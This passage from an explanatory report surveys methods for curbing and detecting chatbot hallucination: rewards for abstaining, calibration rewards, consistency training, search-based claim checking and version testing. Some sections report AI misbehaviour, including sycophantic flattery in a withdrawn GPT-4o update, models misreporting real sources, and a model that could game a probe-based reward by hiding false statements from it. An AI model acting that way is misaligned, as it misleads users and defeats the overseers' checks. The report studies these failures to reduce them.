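The trained models also became more careful on questions from other sources. HotpotQA has questions that combine facts, Natural Questions comes from real Google searches, and FreshQA covers current knowledge. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B with minimal masking.

| Per 100 questions | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Share of given answers that are wrong, before → after |
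|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.0 → 74.3 | 22.0 → 9.7 | 22% → 12% |
| Natural Questions | 49.7 → 43.7 | 43.2 → 24.3 | 47% → 36% |
| FreshQA | 44.0 → about 38 | 44.0 → about 28 | 50% → 42% |
| HotpotQA | 37.0 → 30.2 | 46.7 → 23.7 | 56% → 44% |

The model gave far fewer wrong answers on every set, but it lost more right ones than on TriviaQA. Between a third and nearly half of the answers it still gave to the unfamiliar questions were false. Refusal training left a smaller share of false answers, but on HotpotQA it reduced right answers from 37.0 to 15.7 per 100.

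Altinisik and colleagues also tried training one model on traces from another. With traces from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B declined only 1.5% of questions, hardly more than before training. Traces from the smaller Gemma-2-2B worked much better, raising the figure to about 17%. The researchers think that each family of models represents uncertainty in its own way. But belonging to the same family isn't enough, since Gemma-2-2B declined only about 4% of questions after training on traces from Gemma-2-9B. Developers may have to produce new traces for each new model.

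These models are small, and the questions have short answers. A biography with 30 names and dates would need many verification questions, and checking one fact at a time would produce a very long trace. Larger models may also benefit less. Tan and colleagues found that stable errors make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger. These errors produce little disagreement, so a method that responds to disagreement can do little about them.

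### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers who train reasoning models by reinforcement learning commonly give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing just as ordinary benchmark scores do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to state its confidence after each answer and include that number in the reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

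Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. The researchers call the method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right about when a railway station opened. If it states 70% confidence, it earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 when it is right and −0.7² = −0.49 when it is wrong. The expected reward is

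0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49

If it claims to be certain, its expected reward falls to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.40. If it claims 50%, its expected reward is 0.45. A model whose chance of being right is p earns the highest expected reward, p², by stating p as its confidence. Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Some other ways of scoring confidence fail on that last point. The logarithmic score imposes a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 if it honestly stated 50% confidence, but it could score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.25 and the deliberate error scores 0.

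Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which they had often removed some or all of the relevant passages. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

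| | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Other sets: right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the other sets, rewarding only right answers made the model's stated confidence less reliable than the base model's. RLCR made it more reliable with almost no loss of accuracy. However, an average gap of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model's confidences in contradictory answers sometimes added up to more than 100%. An example would be giving a 70% chance that a station opened in 1871 and a 60% chance that it opened in 1884.

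The model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence as a number. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, the average response shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and the calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the model trained only for right answers to write one, its error fell only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the reward, since an instruction to think about uncertainty added very little.

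RLCR doesn't teach the model to decline to answer. A developer has to set a confidence threshold below which a program withholds the model's answer. The developer can do this after training and can set a higher threshold for medicine than for trivia. How many questions go unanswered depends on the threshold.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, gives the model a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the penalty rule with a 50% threshold, applied to training instead of testing.

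The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Damani and colleagues also use in a modified form. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and three wrong dates. If every response except a right answer scores −1, all four advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under TruthRL, the rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −1, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. "I don't know" then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong date has an advantage of about −0.6.

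"I don't know" earns 0, so its advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, making the group's average negative. When right answers outnumber wrong ones, its advantage is negative. Training therefore pushes the model to decline questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right.

Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and three others. These are the averages for the Llama model without search:

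| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | −20.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | −13.6 |
| Reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for anything else | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | −26.7 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 10.5 |

TruthRL and R-Tuning declined almost the same number of questions, but TruthRL gave 11 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. It was evidently better at choosing which to decline. It also avoided the collapse in mathematics, where it got 84.6% of problems right and declined only 2.7%. When the model received search results with the questions, its right answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4% and its wrong ones fell from 54.1% to 18.8%.

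Changing the reward for declining changes the confidence threshold for answering. If declining earns r points, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2, where p is the probability of being right. Wei and colleagues tried three values of r on their main set of questions, with search results supplied. The figures for right answers below are derived from those they published.

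| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones per 100 questions. The next increase removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones. Caution removes few right answers at first because the model drops its weakest guesses, but it removes more once only better-founded answers remain.

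Stable errors are a problem for this algorithm too. If the model gives the same false date in every response to a question, all the rewards are −1 and the advantages are zero. Training can use the answer key to correct the date only if at least one response in the group differs. The model may still learn caution from other questions and apply it to this one. RLCR has an advantage here, because a wrong answer stated with confidence q earns −q². If one response states the false date with 60% confidence and another with 90%, they earn −0.36 and −0.81, and training can favour the less confident one.

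### Rewarding supported reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through invented facts, and a reward based only on the final answer encourages the invention too. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a reward for the reasoning itself. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, splits the reasoning into single factual claims and compares each with passages retrieved from a knowledge base. The share of claims that the passages support, from 0 to 1, becomes part of the reward. The final answer earns 2 points if it is right, 1 if the model declines to answer and −1 if it is wrong. The model also gains a point for following the required format and loses one for breaking it.

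Leaving aside the other parts of the reward, answering earns more than declining, on average, when 2p − (1 − p) > 1, where p is the chance of being right. The model should therefore answer only when that chance is more than two-thirds. On 300 SimpleQA questions, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek gave 234 wrong answers before KnowRL training and 173 afterwards. It declined 61 questions before and 122 afterwards, and got 5 right both times. The training taught the model to decline more often, which is useful when it knows so few of the answers, but didn't help it recall more facts.

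The retrieved evidence seems to have contributed little to this. When Ren and colleagues removed the reward for supported claims and kept the other two parts, the model gave 182 wrong answers, only 9 more than with the full reward. On a Chinese version of the test, removing that reward cut wrong answers from 175 to 123. Supported reasoning can still lead to an unsupported answer, and when they instead removed the reward for the final answer, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 242.

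The reward for declining mattered much more. When the model lost 1 point for declining, the same as for a wrong answer, it gave 236 wrong answers. It became more cautious early in training and then went back to guessing, because a guess could not score worse than declining.

A probe could provide a reward without any retrieval. Papadatos and Freedman tried a related idea in 2024, using a linear probe to penalize sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) say in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that the technique requires labelled examples, a separately trained probe and access to the model that assigns the rewards. A probe for false statements would need much the same. Its reward would also share the probe's weaknesses, including its poorer detection of stable errors.

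A probe used as a reward may also lose its value as a detector. Training favours any change that lowers the probe's suspicion score, and a model could lower it by representing false statements differently instead of making fewer of them. A developer would need an answer key, or a probe kept out of the training, to tell which had happened.

### Training for agreement alone

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way when irrelevant parts of a prompt change. It needs no answer key, which is useful because answer keys are expensive and many questions don't have one. Irpan and colleagues used it mainly against sycophancy and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Sycophancy can lead to hallucination, for example when a model confirms a wrong date that a user mentioned.

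Chua and colleagues introduced a procedure called bias-augmented consistency training. It uses a plain question and a "wrapped" version in which the user says they prefer a particular wrong answer. The model answers the plain question, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same response to the wrapped version. The target response always comes from the current model. When Irpan and colleagues instead used answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the results were worse for nearly every model, on both sycophancy and general knowledge.

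A second method works on activations. The researchers first copied a small Gemma model's activations on the plain question into its processing of the wrapped one. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the activations in a single layer raised the figure only to 65%. They then trained models to produce similar activations on both prompts by penalizing the squared difference between the plain and wrapped activations over the text the prompts share.

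Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well in Google's Gemma and Gemini models. Accuracy on the plain questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, did not fall, and it rose slightly for two of the larger models. Neither method adds good behaviour that the model lacked. If a model correctly answers that a station opened in 1884, training makes it more likely to give that date to a user who suggests 1871. But if its own answer is 1871, it learns to repeat the error. Irpan and colleagues note that one earlier method differed from theirs by not enforcing consistency on questions the model gets wrong.

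Whether this entrenches errors depends on how the developer picks the target. If the target is a single random answer to the plain question, the spread of answers should stay roughly the same on average, and the model mainly learns to answer wrapped questions the way it answers plain ones. If the target is the model's most common answer, or if the model is rewarded for agreeing with the majority, training makes that answer more common whether it is right or wrong.

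Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it gives the right answer 80% of the time. On the other 40 it gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%. Training that rewards only agreement could, at the extreme, make it always give its most common answer to each question. Accuracy would rise to 60%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would see an improvement.

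A consistency check would tell a different story. Suppose the program releases an answer only if at least nine out of ten samples agree.

| Answers released per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training for agreement | about 23 | about 2 | about 8% |
| After training for agreement | 60 | 40 | 40% |

Before training, the check withheld nearly all the wrong answers because they varied, but it also withheld many right ones. After training, the answers no longer vary, so the check passes everything, including 40 errors that were detectable before. This is the extreme case of a simple model, not an experimental result, but it shows why a gain in accuracy, such as the small one on MMLU, can't rule out that the remaining errors have become harder to find.

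Even the milder form of consistency training could weaken a check that depends on rewording. VeriFY's most effective verification question rewords the original, and it works because a model that doesn't know the answer may give a different one when the wording changes. Training the model to answer all wordings alike would remove that warning. Consistency training could also make the model ignore a user who is right, because the user's suggestion was always wrong in the training data for sycophancy.

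A developer could reduce these risks by training for agreement only on questions with known answers and dropping those the model gets wrong, much as Altinisik and colleagues filter their traces. But consistency training was meant to avoid the need for known answers.

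## How much does checking against outside sources add?

A railway company's records could expose an error that consistency checks miss because the model repeats it every time, since the records don't depend on what the model has learned. There is also a theoretical argument that a hallucination detector needs some information about what is false, in addition to true statements.

### What true statements can't teach

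*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) describes a "world" as a set of true statements. A hallucination detector has a list of possible worlds but no indication of which one is real. It receives true statements about the real world one at a time, and every true statement turns up eventually. It can also check whether the language model would ever produce a given statement. After each true statement it receives, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, which here means the model can produce at least one statement that is false in the real world. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

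A made-up railway line with numbered stations shows why this can be impossible. In one possible world the line has only station 1, in another it has stations 1 and 2, and so on, and in one further world it never ends. A chatbot will state, for every number, that the line has a station with that number, so it hallucinates in every world except the endless one.

An opponent who chooses the order of the examples can defeat any detector. The opponent starts by repeating "the line has a station 1". If that were the whole line, the chatbot would be hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually report hallucination. Once it does, the opponent adds station 2 and repeats the two true statements until the detector reports hallucination again, then does the same with station 3, and so on. Over an infinite run every station appears, so the line is endless and the chatbot never said anything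 false. But the detector reports hallucination infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer.

In general, Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection from true examples is possible exactly when a learner could work out from the same examples which world is real. E. Mark Gold studied that problem in 1967, and Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that it can be solved exactly when each world on the list has a finite set of true statements that rules out every smaller world inside it. Few lists meet this condition. The endless line has no such set, since any finite number of its stations also fits a line that ends.

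In one half of the proof, a learner that has identified the real world can go through all possible statements until it finds a false one that the model would produce. In the other half, someone with a working hallucination detector can run it on each possible world as if that world were a model's output. The true examples eventually rule out every world that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out every world that contains a false one, so only the real world remains.

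The paper's illustration seems to contain a slip. Its worlds are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and the paper claims that no detector works for them. But the smallest number in the examples eventually shows which world is real, so detection is possible. The general theorem doesn't depend on this illustration.

The difficulty disappears in a second version of the problem, where the detector receives every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. It then only has to check whether the model would produce any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will eventually turn up, and if it doesn't, none ever will. This works for every list of worlds that the theory allows. In the railway example, the label "false" on "the line has a station 41" is enough to show that the chatbot hallucinates.

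### What the theorem leaves open

Karbasi and colleagues assume that every statement is clearly true or false, that the examples contain no errors, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that the detector has unlimited time and computing power. These assumptions make detection easier than it is in practice, so the researchers regard their negative result as a strong indication that real detectors face at least as much trouble.

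In other ways, the theorem's standard is stricter than a user needs. The detector must be right in every possible world, and it must judge the model as a whole, so a model with one false statement among a billion true ones counts as hallucinating, just like a model that is usually wrong. In practice, a detector is useful if it gives most false answers a higher suspicion score than most true ones.

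The theorem also treats the model's output as a set of statements and doesn't account for how often the model produces each one. Semantic entropy measures that frequency, so the theorem doesn't conflict with the method's success on errors that vary.

The positive result is equally far from practice. The detector has to wait until the labelled list includes one of the model's false statements, which could take impractically long. It never generalises from one falsehood to another, as a trained probe must. It is still unknown how many labelled examples a reliable detector needs, or what happens when some of the labels are wrong. Karbasi and colleagues see their work as support for training with human feedback, but the theorem supports only the broader point that a detector needs some source of information about which statements are false.

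An outside source can show that some statements are false without anyone labelling them in advance. A record that a station opened in 1884 also shows that 1871 is wrong, because a station has only one opening date. But if the record doesn't mention how many platforms the station had, it doesn't rule out an answer of two. An external check therefore has to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from those it leaves open.

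### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a chatbot writes: "Thornby station opened in 1874 with two platforms. It closed in 1964." An external check could go through four steps:

1. A program splits the answer into claims that make sense alone, such as "Thornby station opened in 1874" and "Thornby station closed in 1964". It has to replace "it" with the station's name, or the search will have nothing to look for.
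2. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, and the program collects passages from the results.
3. A model compares the claim with the passages. It finds a local history that gives 1884 as the opening date and 1964 as the closing date, and nothing about platforms.
4. The program corrects the opening date, keeps the closing date, and either removes the platforms or marks them as unconfirmed.

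FActScore, from 2023, split long texts into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. For each claim, a model runs five Google searches, using earlier results to write each new query, and then decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE grades the text but doesn't correct it.

SAFE checks claims against only the snippets that Google shows under each result. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a true claim may therefore look unsupported because the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the linked page, and that a false claim may pass because a snippet is ambiguous.

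Their own checker can open web pages and PDF files in full. It runs up to five rounds of searching and stops early if the model judges that it has enough evidence. Each round considers five candidate sources and typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF. A program then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a model judges whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim.

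To test the checker, two postgraduate students judged more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often different judges agreed.

| Agreement between | Does the source exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE and the students' joint verdict | 94.0% | 81.8% |
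| An OpenAI model with web search and the joint verdict | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' checker and the joint verdict | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three programs were good at telling whether a source existed, but worse at telling whether it supported the claim. The new checker did best on the second task, but its lead over SAFE was only about seven claims. The test also covered only one field, in which even the students sometimes disagreed.

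The choice of source may matter less for well-documented subjects. *FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's procedure on questions about 38 topics but searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. Some true facts may be on the web but not in Wikipedia, which would explain the weaker agreement on unsupported claims. The two versions may also have flagged different claims, since the correlations only compare totals.

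Later evaluators search more thoroughly. *SAGE* (2025) describes one for short answers, in which a model searches, summarizes the results, checks what is missing and searches again. This takes more work than a single search but gives more reliable verdicts when the evidence is ambiguous.

Companies also sell such checks. One of them, kluster.ai, says its product Verify compares a model's claims with either a source document or web results. Checking against a document is narrower. It can reveal claims in a summary that the document doesn't contain, but not errors in the document itself. The company also uses Verify to rank language models by how often they hallucinate, so any mistakes Verify makes will affect the ranking.

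### Short facts and detailed answers

Web search can nearly solve the problem when a question has one short answer. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and search. Zhao and colleagues measured 41.4% for GPT-5 with thinking but without search, on a sample of the same questions. The two figures come from different experiments, but the gap is far larger than any gain self-verification has produced. About 3% of SimpleQA's questions may contain errors, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

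Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports a benefit from search tools. Google designed the tests, and its own model has the top score. Google kept some questions private so that developers couldn't train on them, but Hacks/Hackers note that newsroom work involves messier material and more time pressure than such tests.

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to resemble longer conversations on harder subjects. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, so each conversation has three answers.

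The instructions require the model to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming. For each of the other three subjects, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions and checked up to five claims from every answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it installs or imports something that doesn't exist, or calls a function that doesn't exist or lacks the stated options.

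The table shows the hallucination rates, in per cent, of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

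Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, mostly because of large gains in research and medicine. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Opus slightly worse on programming.

These rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter a false statement. The test requires citations even when a model can't look them up, and a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. The average also mixes single claims with whole programming responses. Both models date from late 2025, and their makers have since released several newer ones.

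### Real sources that don't support the claim

Search was much better at stopping models from inventing sources than at stopping them from misreporting real ones. On the research questions, the share of Opus's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes the second drop as much smaller, which is true in proportion, but it is larger in percentage points (54 against 32).

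The two shares overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the share of faulty references from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims citing a real source that doesn't support them.

| Per 100 claims on research questions | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
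| The same, with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| The same, with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

With search, GPT-5.2 nearly doubled its supported claims but misreported real sources almost as often as before. Because it cited more real sources overall, the unsupported share of claims with a real source fell from 66% to 49%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

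Fan and colleagues give an example of this kind of error. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but SimpleQA's designers chose questions whose answers should not change over time. A user who clicked the link would find a real paper with the right title and authors, and would have to read it to discover the mistake.

Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. A model that has seen only a paper's title and abstract may fill in the details from its weights, just as it would without search. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus relied more on encyclopedic sources. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the difference between the two models. If so, some of Opus's advantage comes from choosing pages it could read.

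In these experiments, the models searched while writing their answers. A developer could also run a separate check on the finished answer and remove the claims that fail. Suppose that 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, as for Opus with search, and that the checker misjudges 12% of both supported and unsupported claims, roughly the rate at which Fan and colleagues' checker disagreed with the students. About 4 unsupported claims and 62 supported ones would remain. The unsupported share would fall from 30% to about 5.5%, but the check would also remove about 8 supported claims. This estimate is optimistic because a claim that one model got wrong may also be harder than average for the model that checks it.

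### More detail, more to check

Turning on thinking reduced hallucinations for the OpenAI models, but longer thinking brought no steady improvement. On legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across its three settings. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary model.

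Longer thinking also tends to make answers more detailed. Opus cited 734 different sources at the low setting and 1,073 at the high one, and the number of claims that could be checked rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Because the hallucination rate was almost constant, the longer answers gave readers more information but also more unsupported claims, about 650 in the sample instead of about 550.

Errors can also spread through a conversation. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Earlier answers are part of the input, so the model processes a source it invented like any other text. Checking each answer against outside sources before it enters the conversation would therefore be more useful than checking at the end of the conversation. In programming, the rates fell over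 time, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower, such as how to fix one function.

A smaller experiment suggests that questions about real but obscure things most need a search. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to make up details about the obscure ones. The researchers attribute this to the training text, which contains a little about obscure items, enough to prompt a guess but not to make it accurate.

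Search can help with such facts where more training on the same text may not. A base model may never learn a date from a single mention, but a search program needs to find only one page that gives it. That page may also be wrong, and for an obscure subject there may be no other page to contradict it.

### When the source is false

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease, bixonimania, to find out whether chatbots would present it as real. Its symptoms were sore eyes and dark skin around them, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. They described it in a blog post and in two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post papers before peer review.

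They made the hoax easy for a careful reader to spot. Doctors use the ending "-mania" for psychiatric conditions, not eye diseases. The lead author worked at a made-up university in a made-up city. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, from *Star Trek*, and the funding came partly from a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

Several chatbots nevertheless treated the disease as real. Microsoft's Copilot called it intriguing and fairly rare, and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it. Some suggested it to users who listed only the symptoms. A chatbot could have picked up the disease from its training text or from a web search, and the user would see the same false statement either way.

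If a chatbot claims that blue light causes bixonimania and cites one of the preprints, the claim passes both of HalluHard's tests, because the preprint exists and supports it. Reading the full paper would help only if the checker also judged whether the paper was trustworthy. A program that selects the passages most relevant to a claim about blue light would probably leave out the acknowledgements, which contained some of the plainest warnings.

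Requiring several sources is a common safeguard, but it works only if the sources are independent. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the preprints, and the journal retracted it in March 2026. Before the retraction, a program could have counted a blog post, two preprints and a journal article as evidence for the disease, although all four led back to the same team in Gothenburg.

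After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, several AI systems began giving corrected answers. The coverage gave search programs their first reliable source stating that the disease was invented.

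## What does continual testing of a deployed chatbot achieve?

Continual testing checks for changes in a chatbot's answers, which can get better or worse whenever the developer releases a new version, edits the standing instructions that accompany every question or alters the search tool. For example, people could tell that chatbots had corrected their answers about bixonimania only by asking them again.

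### From a sample to a decision

To find out whether a new version hallucinates more than the old one, a developer can go through five steps:

1. Collect questions, either from a fixed list, from writers who produce new ones or from real conversations with the personal details removed.
2. Put every question to both versions, with the same settings and the same access to search.
3. Have people or another model grade the answers, preferably without knowing which version wrote them.
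4. Compare the error rates and calculate whether chance could explain the difference.
5. Decide what to do. The developer can return to the old version (a rollback), retrain the new one, add a check such as a web search, or accept the result.

Continual testing changes what users read only when the developer acts on the results. Suppose a chatbot gives a million factual answers a day, and an update raises the share of false ones from 5% to 6%, or 10,000 more false answers every day. If the developer takes a week to notice and another week to restore the old version, users will have received 140,000 extra false answers. Restoring the old version doesn't retract those answers, and it only brings the error rate back to 5%.

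OpenAI published the results of one such cycle in 2025. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT replies to people in distress, then compared the default model of 15 August with an updated one of 3 October. Replies that fell short of its desired behaviour became 65–80% less common. The same steps apply to hallucination, though that wasn't the subject of this work. OpenAI created some of the test sets for that launch, so the update may perform better on those tests than in real conversations.

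In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. The news site Infobae (2026) reports that users had shared screenshots of the chatbot praising whatever they wrote, and that one person said it had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to immediate reactions such as thumbs-up ratings. It had been measuring its chatbot continually, but partly by whether people liked its answers, and people tend to like agreement.

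### A false alarm from 2023

The best-known early comparison of versions is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published in July 2023. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, including one that asked whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy on that task fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months, and many readers concluded that the model had become much worse.

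The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program that always answers "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, although neither can do any mathematics. A change in the model's habitual guess could therefore look like the loss of an ability. Chen and his co-authors later used equal numbers of primes and non-primes. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

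Their programming test had a different fault. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the test ran the marks as part of the program, so the share of programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, so the code itself had improved.

These results no longer describe current models, but anyone comparing versions can repeat the mistakes. A hallucination test made up entirely of questions about things that don't exist would favour a version that declines to answer every question. A grader that looks for a date only in the first sentence would penalize a version that puts it in the second.

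A model's name may not identify which version was tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, says that the company's coding tool, Codex, still used the July versions of the models under the same names. Comparisons therefore need to record the date and product as well as the model's name.

### Conversations that users flagged

The same report describes three sets of prompts that OpenAI uses to test for hallucination. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts. The second consists of conversations, stripped of identifying details, in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

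A language model with web access checks the answers for factual errors. For each set, OpenAI reports the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one. These shares can differ greatly. If a chatbot writes ten responses with 20 claims each, and the only errors are two false claims in one response, 1% of the claims are false and 10% of the responses contain an error.

OpenAI compared the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced. Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower on all three test sets. Luna's were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

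The next generation followed in September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the areas where the cheaper models share GPT-6 Astra's advances. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*, OpenAI tested this on conversations where users had flagged errors, and GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor. At higher effort settings, GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost.

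OpenAI has kept up this kind of test. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) each have a section on cases that users flagged.

### Why flagged errors don't give the ordinary error rate

The September result doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is wrong half as often in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that its August figures come from prompts chosen to provoke hallucination and don't reflect how common hallucination is in ChatGPT.

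Every conversation in the flagged set contains an error by an earlier model, so the set is much harder than ordinary use. It also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Someone who asks when Thornby station opened usually doesn't know the date, so they have no reason to flag a wrong one. The set therefore underrepresents plausible inventions compared with errors that users can recognize.

The selection can also favour the new version. Suppose an old and a new version each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, but only 25 of their errors are on the same questions. Both have an error rate of 5%. If users flag all 50 of the old version's errors and the developer turns them into a test, the old version will fail all 50 questions (assuming it repeats its errors) and the new one will fail 25. The new version seems to make half as many mistakes because the test omits the other 25 questions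 it got wrong.

Errors that vary from run to run add a second distortion. If the old version made 50 errors, 25 may be stable and the other 25 on questions it gets wrong 40% of the time. It would then make only about 35 errors when answering the same questions again. A developer who compared the new version's answers with the old version's original flagged answers would credit the new version with about 15 corrections that the old version would also have made. Running both versions again removes this distortion but not the first.

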